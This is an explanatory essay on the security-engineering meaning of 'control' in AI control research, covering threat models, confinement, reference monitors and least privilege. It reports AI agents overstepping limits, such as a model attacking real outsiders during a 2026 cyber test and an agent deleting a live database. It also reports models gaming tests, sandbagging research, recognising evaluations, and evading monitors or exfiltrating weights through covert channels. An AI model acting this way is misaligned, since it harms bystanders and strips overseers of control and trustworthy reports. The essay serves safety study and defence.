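# The security-engineering meaning of "control" in AI control research

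## AI agents, scheming and security engineering

AI control is research on how to get useful work from AI models safely, even if those models are secretly working against the people who run them. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They took their idea of control from computer security and from how organisations handle employees who may not be trustworthy. Control engineers, pilots and legislators use the word differently, which causes confusion when a company or government promises to keep AI "under control".

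### From a trained model to a coding agent

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, whereas a current AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The model's behaviour depends on those values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and over weeks or months the network picks up general patterns. Post-training then fits the model to a purpose. Developers may give it worked examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For computer code, the reward can be automatic, since a program either passes its tests or fails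 them. No one writes down how the finished model will behave, and CSET notes that human experts can't fully interpret or predict its behaviour.

A model on its own only produces outputs such as text. It becomes an AI agent when developers wrap it in software that lets it take actions with tools, such as running commands, reading files or browsing the web. This software can be very simple. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), a talk to security specialists, Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, described the short program that runs his own agent. It prompts the model for a command, runs that command on the computer, returns the output to the model, and repeats until the model stops.

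An AI company can give such a coding agent permission to edit the company's code and start experiments on its computers. The agent then contributes to both the engineering and the research needed to build a leading model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Much of this already happens at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026, and that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts.

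What an agent can do depends on its permissions as much as on its skill. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that only makes code run faster on AI chips with one that designs and trains new models. If they go wrong, the first can waste money, while the second can shape the company's next model and the tests that model has to pass.

Most of the time, nobody is watching a coding agent while it works. Shlegeris had to press a key before the first version of his agent could run any command. He later removed this step, because an agent that needed his attention every few seconds for some harmless command was worthless to him. Companies face the same pressure on a larger scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

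### Alignment, scheming and the limits of testing

Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned model pursues something else, and may do so very competently. Reinforcement learning can cause misalignment because it rewards what developers measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can learn to write code that passes them without completing the task.

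Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as misalignment combined with covertness, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and conceals this from them. A coding agent that makes a forbidden change and hides it in an innocent-looking edit would be scheming, while one that openly ignores an instruction is only misaligned. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of the research, divides a claim of scheming into three parts that each need their own evidence: the model has goals that diverge from human ones, it tends to pursue them without prompting, and it uses subterfuge because it registers the divergence. The review also distinguishes capability, which is what a model could do if it tried, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. An experiment in which a model deceives someone because it was instructed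 to shows only a capability.

The obvious way to find out whether a model is aligned is to test it. How much a pass is worth depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to pass too. In terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned) ÷ P(pass if misaligned)

Suppose an aligned model passes a safety test 99 times in 100 and a misaligned one passes 10 times in 100. A pass then raises the odds that a model is aligned about tenfold. But a scheming model that recognises the test would behave well during it, so the ratio between the two pass rates falls towards one and a pass barely changes the odds. Shlegeris compares this to screening job applicants by asking whether they are spies, which a real spy can easily deny.

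Models recognise tests increasingly often, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct result, in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish a company's deployed models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

A model can pass a test and still be misaligned, even if it isn't deceiving anyone, because the test covered the wrong situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) further trained a misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but much of the misalignment returned in a coding context. A company that tested a coding agent only with the standard questions could therefore miss the problem.

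Asking the model directly doesn't help much either. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the situation in simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real outsider. In some runs they let the model carry on with its task, and in others they questioned it. The more information they added, the more often the model answered that an attack would harm a real person and was off limits. But its conduct did not change, and with all 16 pieces in place it continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven models they examined frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would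 harm real people. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

None of this establishes that deployed models scheme in the full sense. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, which looks more like motivated reasoning than a concealed plan. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports some evidence that the models it tested do not tend to sabotage safety research, but warns that more capable models would probably recognise the test situations more easily. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and found the overall case for loss of control only "weakly plausible". That grade describes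 the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, and it covers systems up to mid-2025.

Evidence from ordinary use is newer and rougher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion alone probably doesn't explain the rise. But the category includes misaligned acts with no concealment, and the count depends on what users chose to post. None of the incidents was catastrophic. Still, a clean test record doesn't seem enough to rule out scheming in ordinary use. CSET likens testing to a background check on a new employee, which is worth doing but not enough on its own.

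### Accident, misuse and deliberate action

Suppose the coding agent wipes out a month of the company's experimental results. The damage could have come about in quite different ways.

An agent may cause damage by accident, because it misread its task or kept going after finishing it. Shlegeris once asked his agent to work out how to connect to another computer. It connected, then did several things he had not asked for, including starting to reinstall the operating system, and left the machine unable to start. There is no sign that the agent intended the damage.

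It could also be misuse, where a human adversary uses the agent as a tool. An employee with a grudge might order the deletion, or an outsider who has compromised the agent might use it to sabotage the company's research or steal its secrets. Misuse of AI models already happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude models, which Anthropic reported detecting and blocking in September 2025.

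Alternatively, the model may have deleted the results deliberately because they would have exposed something about it. CSET's examples of this kind of risk include an agent that uses the company's computers for unauthorised experiments, and one that covertly influences the training of a later model so that the later model shares its goals. "Deliberately" here means that the model selects actions for their effects and would select others if those actions stopped working, which need not imply consciousness.

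The remedies differ accordingly. Clearer instructions and backups deal with many accidents, and a company can dismiss the employee or shut out the intruder. But if a model deleted the results for a reason, restoring the files doesn't remove that reason, and every other copy of the model the company is running has it too.

Real cases do not always fit one category. A saboteur who tampers with training data may plant a goal that the model later pursues without further orders, so the case begins as misuse and ends as deliberate action by the model. The July 2026 incident is also hard to classify. Nobody ordered an attack on outsiders, and the steps were clearly purposeful, but their purpose was to complete the assigned exercise.

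### Planning for an adversary

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, defined security engineering as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". Safety engineering commonly deals with error and mischance, such as worn parts, operator mistakes and storms. Security engineering also has to deal with malice, which changes the method.

The best-known image of the difference between reliability and security comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*. The paper is about the short exchanges of messages that computers use to verify each other's identity. An exchange may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding faults in well-known designs years after publication, because an opponent could alter messages at will. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*, the security specialist Bruce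 Schneier used the image to explain that a reliable program has to cope with "Murphy's computer", on which things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to run on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary keeps trying to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Suppose two reviewers check each change the coding agent makes, and each misses one dangerous change in a hundred. If the dangerous changes are honest mistakes and the reviewers' lapses are independent, only one in ten thousand gets past both, which a safety engineer may consider acceptable. That figure assumes that the mistakes fall at random. An adversary looks for a kind of change that both reviewers miss, and if one exists, the low average miss rate offers no protection against it.

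Adversaries also tend to ignore the strong parts of a system. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers had protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff, the price per unit. Customers could obtain tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent, which kept a meter running almost forever. Surveys of banks and meter systems found that most real security failures came from blunders in design and management that somebody noticed and exploited, and few from a broken cipher. Adversaries adapt to new defenses, too. When satellite television companies began switching off the decoder cards of customers who had stopped paying, hackers found a way to block the message, and later to reactivate cards that had already been switched off.

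A safety engineer can estimate the coding agent's future fault rate by counting the faults in last year's code. But if the agent is scheming, last year's good work predicts very little, because an agent waiting for a valuable opportunity would have done the same good work. The agent also already has permissions the company gave it, so it resembles a disloyal employee (an "insider" in security terms) more than an outside attacker.

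Planning for a scheming AI takes a lot of effort, though such an AI may not exist, and CSET points out that these safeguards add friction to daily research. The older work is also still necessary, because an agent with no hidden goals can still delete a database.

### Four questions about control

Saying that the company has the coding agent "under control" does not specify who controls it. It could be the engineers who assign the work, a security team, or the executives who can order a shutdown. When automated monitors do nearly all the checking, it is not obvious that any of these people has control in practice. Uuk and colleagues adopt the developer's point of view, but a government or a customer could reasonably ask for control of its own.

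Safety methods can aim to control a model's goals, its individual actions, or only the results. Alignment works on the goals. AI control targets the results, and a model counts as controlled in a given deployment if it could not cause a specified unacceptable harm even if it tried. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might restrain a misaligned model.

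Whether a control works also depends on the threat. A safeguard that prevents accidents may not stop a thief, and one that stops a thief may not stop the agent itself. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* uses "control" more broadly, for tools that people apply once a system is in use, as distinct from the methods used to build it.

The meaning of "losing control" is perhaps the least settled of the four. For Uuk and colleagues, it happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If the coding agent slips a forbidden change past review on Monday night, and an engineer finds and reverses it on Tuesday morning, the company may have lost control by Uuk and colleagues' standard, since it could not predict what its agent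 would do, but not by the report's.

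## What it means for an AI to be controlled

Redwood Research's *AI Control* describes an AI as controlled "if it is unable to cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned". Redwood's essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* gives a fuller definition, which applies to the safeguards. Safeguards have "the control property" if a model that may be scheming could not find and carry out a way around them that would have more than a small probability of causing an unacceptable outcome.

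Control can be described as a property of the model or of its safeguards. Both descriptions are shorthand for a relation between the model and its safeguards, which also depends on where the model is working and which outcomes count as unacceptable.

### The definition and its parts

Written out in full, a model M, working in a deployment D under safeguards S, is controlled with respect to a list of harms H if the following holds for every plan p that M could find and carry out there:

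P(a harm in H occurs | M follows p in D under S) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small probability that the company has decided to accept. The formula means that if the model tried to cause one of these harms, it would almost certainly fail. The model's goals are not part of the formula. M matters only through its capabilities, meaning the range of plans it could find and carry out. Two models with the same capabilities and opposite goals therefore get the same verdict in the same deployment.

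The "if" in the definition is counterfactual. It concerns what would happen if the model tried, whether or not it ever does, just as engineers can rate a bridge safe for 40 tonnes although nothing heavier than ten has ever crossed it. In elementary logic, by contrast, "if the model tries, it fails" is true whenever the model doesn't try. On that reading, any model would count as controlled simply by behaving well.

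"The model" usually means many running copies, often alongside other models, and scheming models might collude. Redwood Research therefore first asks which of a company's models could plausibly be scheming, and then what those models could do together. The answer is valid only until the company retrains a model or gives it a better tool, since either change can make new plans possible.

The deployment includes what the agent works on and what it can access. A model that is controlled while it tidies up a website may not be controlled while it trains the company's next model. Redwood Research also counts a model's training, evaluation and internal use by the company as deployment, because a capable model could do damage before any customer has seen it.

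The safeguards can be almost anything that makes the harm harder to cause. Automated monitors may select actions for people to review, and the company may restrict the agent's access or harden its own computers. Redwood Research reports a common misconception that control is only about good oversight. If a task is too hard to check, the company can also give it to a weaker model or a person.

Whether an AI counts as controlled depends on which harms are on the list. An agent that is allowed to edit code can always introduce a bug, so no useful agent would be "unable to cause damage" if every kind of damage counted. Redwood Research's examples of unacceptable outcomes are much more serious, such as the model copying its own weights out of the company's servers or hacking the company's datacentre. A model that wastes an afternoon of computing time can still be controlled with respect to those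 outcomes.

Redwood Research's definition of control also has a time limit, requiring only that a scheming AI be unable to cause a catastrophe before the company catches it. An attempt that ends in detection therefore counts as a success for the safeguards. Redwood reasons that a company that has caught its model has clear evidence of serious misalignment and is much more likely to shut it down. This prediction is plausible, but a company under commercial pressure might fix the specific vulnerability and keep using the model, and the definition would not cover what happened next.

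### Four test cases

The definition classifies some cases differently than ordinary usage would. In the table, the well-meaning model and the locked-away model are both capable of serious harm.

| Case | Controlled? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| A model too weak to do harm | Yes, with no safeguards | Not settled |
| A well-meaning model with unlimited access | No | Yes |
| A scheming model whose safeguards hold | Yes | No |
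| A dangerous model, locked away and unused | Yes, while the lock holds | Not settled |

When companies test whether a new system has dangerous abilities, they are already checking whether it is too weak to cause harm. Redwood Research treats such a test as a special case of testing for control, in which the company has no safeguards and relies on the model's incompetence. Passing the test establishes nothing about the model's goals, because the model may have picked up goals that nobody intended and lack the skill to act on them. For very weak systems, it may hardly make sense to ask whether their goals are aligned. Paul Christiano (2018) points out in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with the person it works for, it is unclear what being aligned with that person would mean.

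Even a weak model can do harm if its permissions are broad enough. CSET mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

An aligned model can still be uncontrolled. Suppose a model pursues only its developers' goals and holds every password in the company. It may never do any harm, but it is not controlled, because nothing would stop it if it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Redwood Research accepts this result and allows for AIs that are "uncontrollable" but safe because they are aligned. "Uncontrollable" is a stronger word than "uncontrolled", because it means that a model is so capable that no feasible safeguards would hold it. The company could bring the model in this example under control by taking away some of its passwords.

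A model with good intentions can still be unsafe in some respects. In Christiano's account, an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

The researchers had in mind a scheming model whose safeguards hold. The coding agent would tamper with the next model's training if it could, but it can't get the change through, so it is controlled even though it is misaligned. The same agent could become uncontrolled without changing at all, for example if the security team switched off the monitors over a holiday.

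Redwood Research objects to safety researchers' habit of calling a system "aligned" when they mean that it is safe and useful. People who rely on control are safe only because they are vigilant, and they may see no need for vigilance if they believe that their model is aligned. In the dialogue *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave this as the reason for choosing the word "control", which suggests that somebody has to keep watching, though he disliked the word in other ways.

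The dangerous model that nobody uses is controlled if its weights stay on a disconnected machine in a vault, because it can't cause any of the listed harms from there. This is true even if nobody knows whether the model is aligned, but the model also does no work while it is there.

### Usefulness as a second requirement

By the definition alone, the vault would be a perfect safeguard for every model. It fails as a research goal because researchers also want useful work from the models. The dialogue with Greenblatt puts safety first and usefulness second. Usefulness is therefore an additional requirement on the safeguards rather than part of what "controlled" means, and it rules out the vault, which is the easiest way to meet the definition.

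Redwood Research combines the two demands in a single quantity:

E[utility | scheming]

A deployment can be scored by how good the outcome would be on average if the model were competently trying to cause bad outcomes. If using no AI scores zero, a model locked in a vault also scores about zero, because it causes no catastrophe and writes no code. A capable schemer with no safeguards scores far below zero. Safeguards are worth using if they bring the score above zero, which means the company gains more from the schemer's labour than it loses through its remaining chances to do harm.

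A schemer could keep that score low without attempting any of the listed harms. If the coding agent deliberately does mediocre research, it is still controlled with respect to stealing weights and hacking datacentres, but the company gets little useful research from it.

Redwood Research wants to use the first AIs that could substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by speeding up research and development perhaps thirtyfold. A model that is locked away can't help with that, and in the meantime a less careful developer may build something more dangerous. The safeguards also can't take up too much of a company's resources. Redwood Research guessed that control might take 10% of them once AI assistance had doubled the company's speed, but warned that no one could estimate this well until people had seriously tried to implement control.

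Greenblatt's partner in the dialogue worried that this second requirement would lead the field to judge itself by the work it gets out of AIs, and so to always want more capable ones. He also expected companies to use control mainly to speed up the development of stronger models. Greenblatt conceded that this could make control research harmful on balance, but replied that preventing a misaligned AI from escaping does not obviously help anyone build a stronger one. His reply seems right about security measures, but less so about methods that mainly make an untrusted model more productive.

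Greenblatt also had a moral reservation, because he thought it would be "decently evil" to simply use AIs that really did not want to work for people. He hoped to reach some kind of deal with them, though a model can be controlled without agreeing to anything.

### Aligned, obedient, corrigible and switched off

Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This describes the AI's motives, and he explicitly excludes its knowledge and ability. "Controlled" describes ability and leaves out motives, so an AI can be either one without the other.

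The two still combine when a company estimates its risk. Redwood Research, which in this context uses "alignment" to mean just that a model isn't scheming, suggests roughly this calculation:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model schemes) × P(catastrophe | the model schemes)

Alignment work lowers the chance that a model schemes, and control work lowers the chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards. If each chance is 10%, the overall risk is 1%. Redwood Research would strongly prefer companies to have both defences, but it can imagine emergencies in which a company has to deploy a model with only one.

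Control is different from obedience, which means doing as one is told. A record of obedience does not show that an agent is controlled, because an agent that was scheming and waiting for its chance would have the same record. A controlled agent may also refuse instructions, as long as its refusals can't lead to any of the listed harms. Obedience can itself cause harm, since an agent that obeys everyone will obey a thief. Obedience also differs from alignment. Christiano's aligned assistant tries to work out what the operator wants, which sometimes means asking a question before carrying out an order.

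A corrigible AI lets people change its goals or turn it off, and does not resist or deceive them. Corrigibility is a disposition, so it belongs with alignment. A corrigible coding agent won't interfere when an engineer tries to turn it off. Control means that the agent can't interfere in a way that leads to one of the listed harms, even if it wants to. In the dialogue, Greenblatt mentions strong corrigibility as one thing that might make it acceptable to let AIs run without human oversight. Control normally depends on that oversight, so it doesn't justify removing it.

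Designing a corrigible agent is a research problem of its own. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some kinds of learning agent can become indifferent to whether anyone interrupts them. But an agent indifferent to its off switch won't protect the switch from damage, and might break it by accident while doing other work. A company relying on control would treat the switch as security equipment and check whether the agent could reach it.

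Control is a claim about what a model could do while running, whereas "switched off" describes only its current state. Being able to switch a model off helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model can't prevent the shutdown. In a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, Brian Clegg objected that the book gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Cutting the power would stop a program that runs in one building, but it would not undo a flaw that a coding agent had planted in someone else's software the week before.

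### From the AI box to AI control

The oldest proposal for containing a dangerous AI was to put it in a box, meaning an isolated computer with very narrow channels to the outside world. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that this would not work. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and expected that it would eventually offer them helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.

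Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a milder version in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, and they found considerable difficulties even with that. The paper's subtitle, "using and controlling an Oracle AI", already pairs usefulness with control.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the subject its best-known name in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted by the economist Joshua Gans, he defined the "control problem" as the problem of ensuring that the superintelligence a project is building "will not harm the project's interests". *Superintelligence 13* explains his reasoning. Anyone who hires an employee faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, because the employee may have other interests. Developers face a second version of this problem, with the AI in the employee's place.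 Bostrom did not think they could solve it by watching how the AI behaves, so he looked for two other kinds of methods.

Capability control limits what the AI can do. Methods include boxing, "stunting" (restricting the AI's abilities or information) and "tripwires" (shutting the system down if a test reveals something dangerous). Motivation selection, as the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* summarises it, shapes what the AI wants to do. Developers might specify its goals directly, give it modest ambitions, have it work out suitable values indirectly, or start from a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.

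Redwood Research's sense of "controlled" comes from the capability side of this division but doesn't match it exactly. Bostrom also counted incentives as capability control, where developers make it in the AI's interest to cooperate. An incentive works only on an AI that wants the reward or fears the penalty. A model held back by incentives alone would not be controlled in Redwood Research's sense, because it could still cause harm if it chose to.

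The tension between control and usefulness was also clear by then. The reading-group guide notes that a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and that it may be hard to limit an AI enough to make it safe without making it useless. It adds that such methods might only hold back a superintelligence until someone less careful built another. But it also suggests that a constrained AI might be almost as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation, and it mentions earlier blog posts by its author and by Christiano on getting useful work out of adversarial agents. So the central idea of AI control was circulating about nine years before the field had its present name.

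Christiano, meanwhile, defined "AI control" differently in *Scalable AI control*, as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. One of his examples is a learning system whose user presses a button to reward it for good work. This might work for a weak system, but a stronger one that cared only about the reward could manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button. Christiano therefore rejected the technique as not scalable. He wanted methods that would keep working as AI improved.

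The later meaning of "control" is nearly the opposite on this point. Redwood Research calls its approach fundamentally limited and expects it to fail against sufficiently powerful models. It is betting that AIs will become both very dangerous and very useful some time before they become uncontrollable, and that control can work during that period.

In November 2016 Christiano still distinguished the terms. His post *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* treated control as narrower than safety in general and broader than teaching an AI human values. The following year he switched from "control" to "alignment". In a comment headed *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he recalls that Rob Bensinger and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, had proposed the word as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem.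 He also moved his blog from ai-control.com to ai-alignment.com.

Bostrom's control problem was how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's. Christiano explained in 2018 that alignment meant avoiding that difference in the first place, and he expressly excluded putting the AI in a secure box. "Alignment" therefore covered only part of what "the control problem" had covered, and methods for coping with an AI that turned out to be misaligned no longer had an obvious name.

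The broad sense of "control" remained in use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave his book *Human Compatible* (2019) the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell asks how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He proposes replacing machines that pursue fixed goals with ones that treat human choices as evidence of what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so would be evidence about their preferences. Bostrom would have classed this as motivation selection, and in Redwood Research's vocabulary the book is mostly about alignment.

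Redwood Research introduced the narrow sense in December 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which studied how weaker, trusted models could help oversee a stronger, untrusted one. CSET credits Redwood with coining "AI control", which is true of this sense of the phrase, but Christiano had already used the words for years. Redwood pointed out that others used "control" differently, citing the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which used the word mainly for how far developers can shape an AI through training. Redwood's paper added two things to the older work on boxes: a way to test a given set of safeguards against a red team (people or models assigned to attack the system), and the requirement that the safeguards leave the model useful.

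The narrow sense spread fairly slowly at first. According to CSET, none of the research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about control. The first conference on the subject, ControlConf, took place in March 2025, and Redwood Research now runs it every year. Google DeepMind has since described control as a second "line of defense" for use if a model is misaligned. The phrase "AI control systems" also appears in the US government's AI Action Plan.

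As more people use the term, they use it more loosely. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes AI control as the mechanisms that can manage and restrain an AI system if it acts against human interests, including a kill switch. A kill switch that the coding agent could disable would fit that description, but it would not make the agent controlled in Redwood Research's sense.

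## What AI control takes from computer security

Shlegeris considered several other fields before he settled on computer security. His talk mentions bridge and chemical plant engineering, Coast Guard patrol scheduling, cryptography, and books on preventing coups. He found computer security by far the most relevant, especially its work on insiders, but warned that AI control "will not entirely follow from security".

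Most of the borrowed ideas date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share large computers. Earlier machines had served one user at a time, so operators could protect a secret job by running it alone. On a shared machine, secret and unclassified programs were in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart. Many users could also write their own programs, so a dishonest user could write one to attack the operating system. A coding agent is in much the same position, since it can write programs and run them on a shared system.

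### The threat model

A threat model states who the adversary is, what it wants, what it can do and what must be protected. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), James P. Anderson reported the findings of an Air Force panel, which wanted designers to define the threats before designing a system to withstand them. Designers of commercial systems had skipped this step and assumed that any violation would be an accident, so their safeguards mostly served to contain accidents.

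The main adversary the panel considered was the "malicious user", who already has access to the system. Anderson explains that the term avoids futile arguments about motives, because the defence is the same whether the user is a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. AI control likewise leaves the model's goals out of its definition of "controlled".

A company still has to decide which harms to plan for. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Google DeepMind has sorted rogue AI behaviour into three categories. "Loss of control" includes a model setting up a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself, "work sabotage" includes quietly degrading safety research, and "direct harm" includes stealing model weights or destroying critical assets. Google DeepMind modelled this taxonomy on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained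 by the US nonprofit MITRE. ATT&CK draws on many years of real intrusions, but the record for AI agents is much shorter, so a threat model for them involves more guesswork.

Security engineers also assume that the adversary knows how the defences work. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which in cryptography means that only the key is secret. Shlegeris repeats a version that he attributes to the US National Security Agency, which says that designers should expect the first unit of every device to go straight to the Kremlin. The assumption isn't especially pessimistic for a coding agent, which may have learned about common safeguards from published research and may have to read the company's code as part of its job.

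### Confinement

Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The program needs the customer's private data, and the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass the data on to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might use storage, such as a file that its owner can read later. It might use a legitimate channel such as the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy and the amount could encode a message. Or it might use a covert channel, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

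Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer should also determine what goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer would calculate the amount of the bill from the owner's published prices.

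Steven Lipner, who had sat on the Air Force panel, replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that closing the covert channels would slow the system unreasonably, though the other channels could be closed with little overhead. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, limiting how much information a channel can carry.

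CSET applies a similar idea to AI. The weights of leading models are very large files, so limiting the total data that can leave a datacentre makes it harder for an agent to copy itself out. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 2 gigabytes a day, the copy would take at least 500 days. The same limit would not protect a password, which takes up only a few bytes.

Some of Lampson's analysis applies well to AI control. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, and the same is true of control. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. A model with fixed weights meets this requirement by default, although companies often undermine this by giving agents notes to consult or a shared codebase to work in.

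The analysis fits the agent's useful output less well. A customer can calculate a bill in advance, but a company that already knew exactly what its agent's code should be wouldn't need the agent. The code is therefore a legitimate channel that the company has to leave open, and it can cause harm even if no secret leaks. Lampson set this problem aside. He noted that a program might "not perform as advertised", and saw no general technical solution short of certifying it. He thought the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence, but that is much less reassuring if an agent is trying to make sabotaged code look correct.

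Companies can restrict the channel without closing it completely. CSET mentions requiring agents to write code that people can easily read, and giving an agent only part of a task so that it lacks the context for a sophisticated attack.

### The reference monitor

The Air Force panel's central proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The panel pictured the list as an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A small one for the AI company could look like this:

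| | Website code | Training code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read, write | Read | No access |
| Research engineer | Read, write | Read, write | No access |
| Training system | No access | Run | Read, write |

The panel set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can grant any permission. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

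As a counterexample, Anderson described a Honeywell computer then in use. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the operating system, which also acted on users' behalf. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism would have meant verifying between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Security testers had already broken into the operating system several times.

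A company can put a reference monitor between its coding agent and its files. The monitor works as well for an AI model as for a person because it only checks permissions and doesn't have to judge intentions. For the same reason, it can't distinguish good work from bad. If the agent has permission to edit the website code, the monitor allows both honest and sabotaged edits.

AI control therefore adds a monitor in another sense, a person or program, often a second AI model, that judges whether the agent's activity looks harmful. An AI monitor meets the panel's requirements poorly, because nobody can fully verify a large neural network and the monitor must read material the agent wrote, which gives the agent some chance to influence it. It can judge the content of an edit, which a reference monitor can't, but its judgements are only probably right. A company needs both mechanisms, and shouldn't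 give the AI monitor a decision that a simple permission could settle.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The best known is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges needed for the job. They meant it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to check when a privilege is misused.

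Several of the other principles support it. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a program has no access until somebody grants it. If the designers forget to grant a permission the program needs, the program can't do its work and someone soon complains, whereas a permission granted by accident may go unnoticed for years. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access, as the reference monitor does. "Separation of privilege" requires two keys for a sensitive action, much as a company might require a second person's approval.

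CSET gives the example of a coding agent that can propose changes to a company's code but can't make them permanent without human review. Another example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given agents internet access during the July 2026 exercise in which a model attacked real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during the tests and reconsidering their design. Internet access gave the agents the tools a real attacker would have, so the Institute had to decide how much of that realism it could do without.

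Least privilege is easiest to apply when the job is known in advance, as with a payroll program that needs only the payroll files. But if a company asks its AI agent to find out why a training run is going badly, neither may know at the start which files the agent will need. Shlegeris argues that AIs can't automate most AI research without access that they could misuse. Even the minimum access needed for such a broad job may be extensive. The company can reduce it by splitting the job into smaller ones and withdrawing permissions after each, though this slows the work somewhat.

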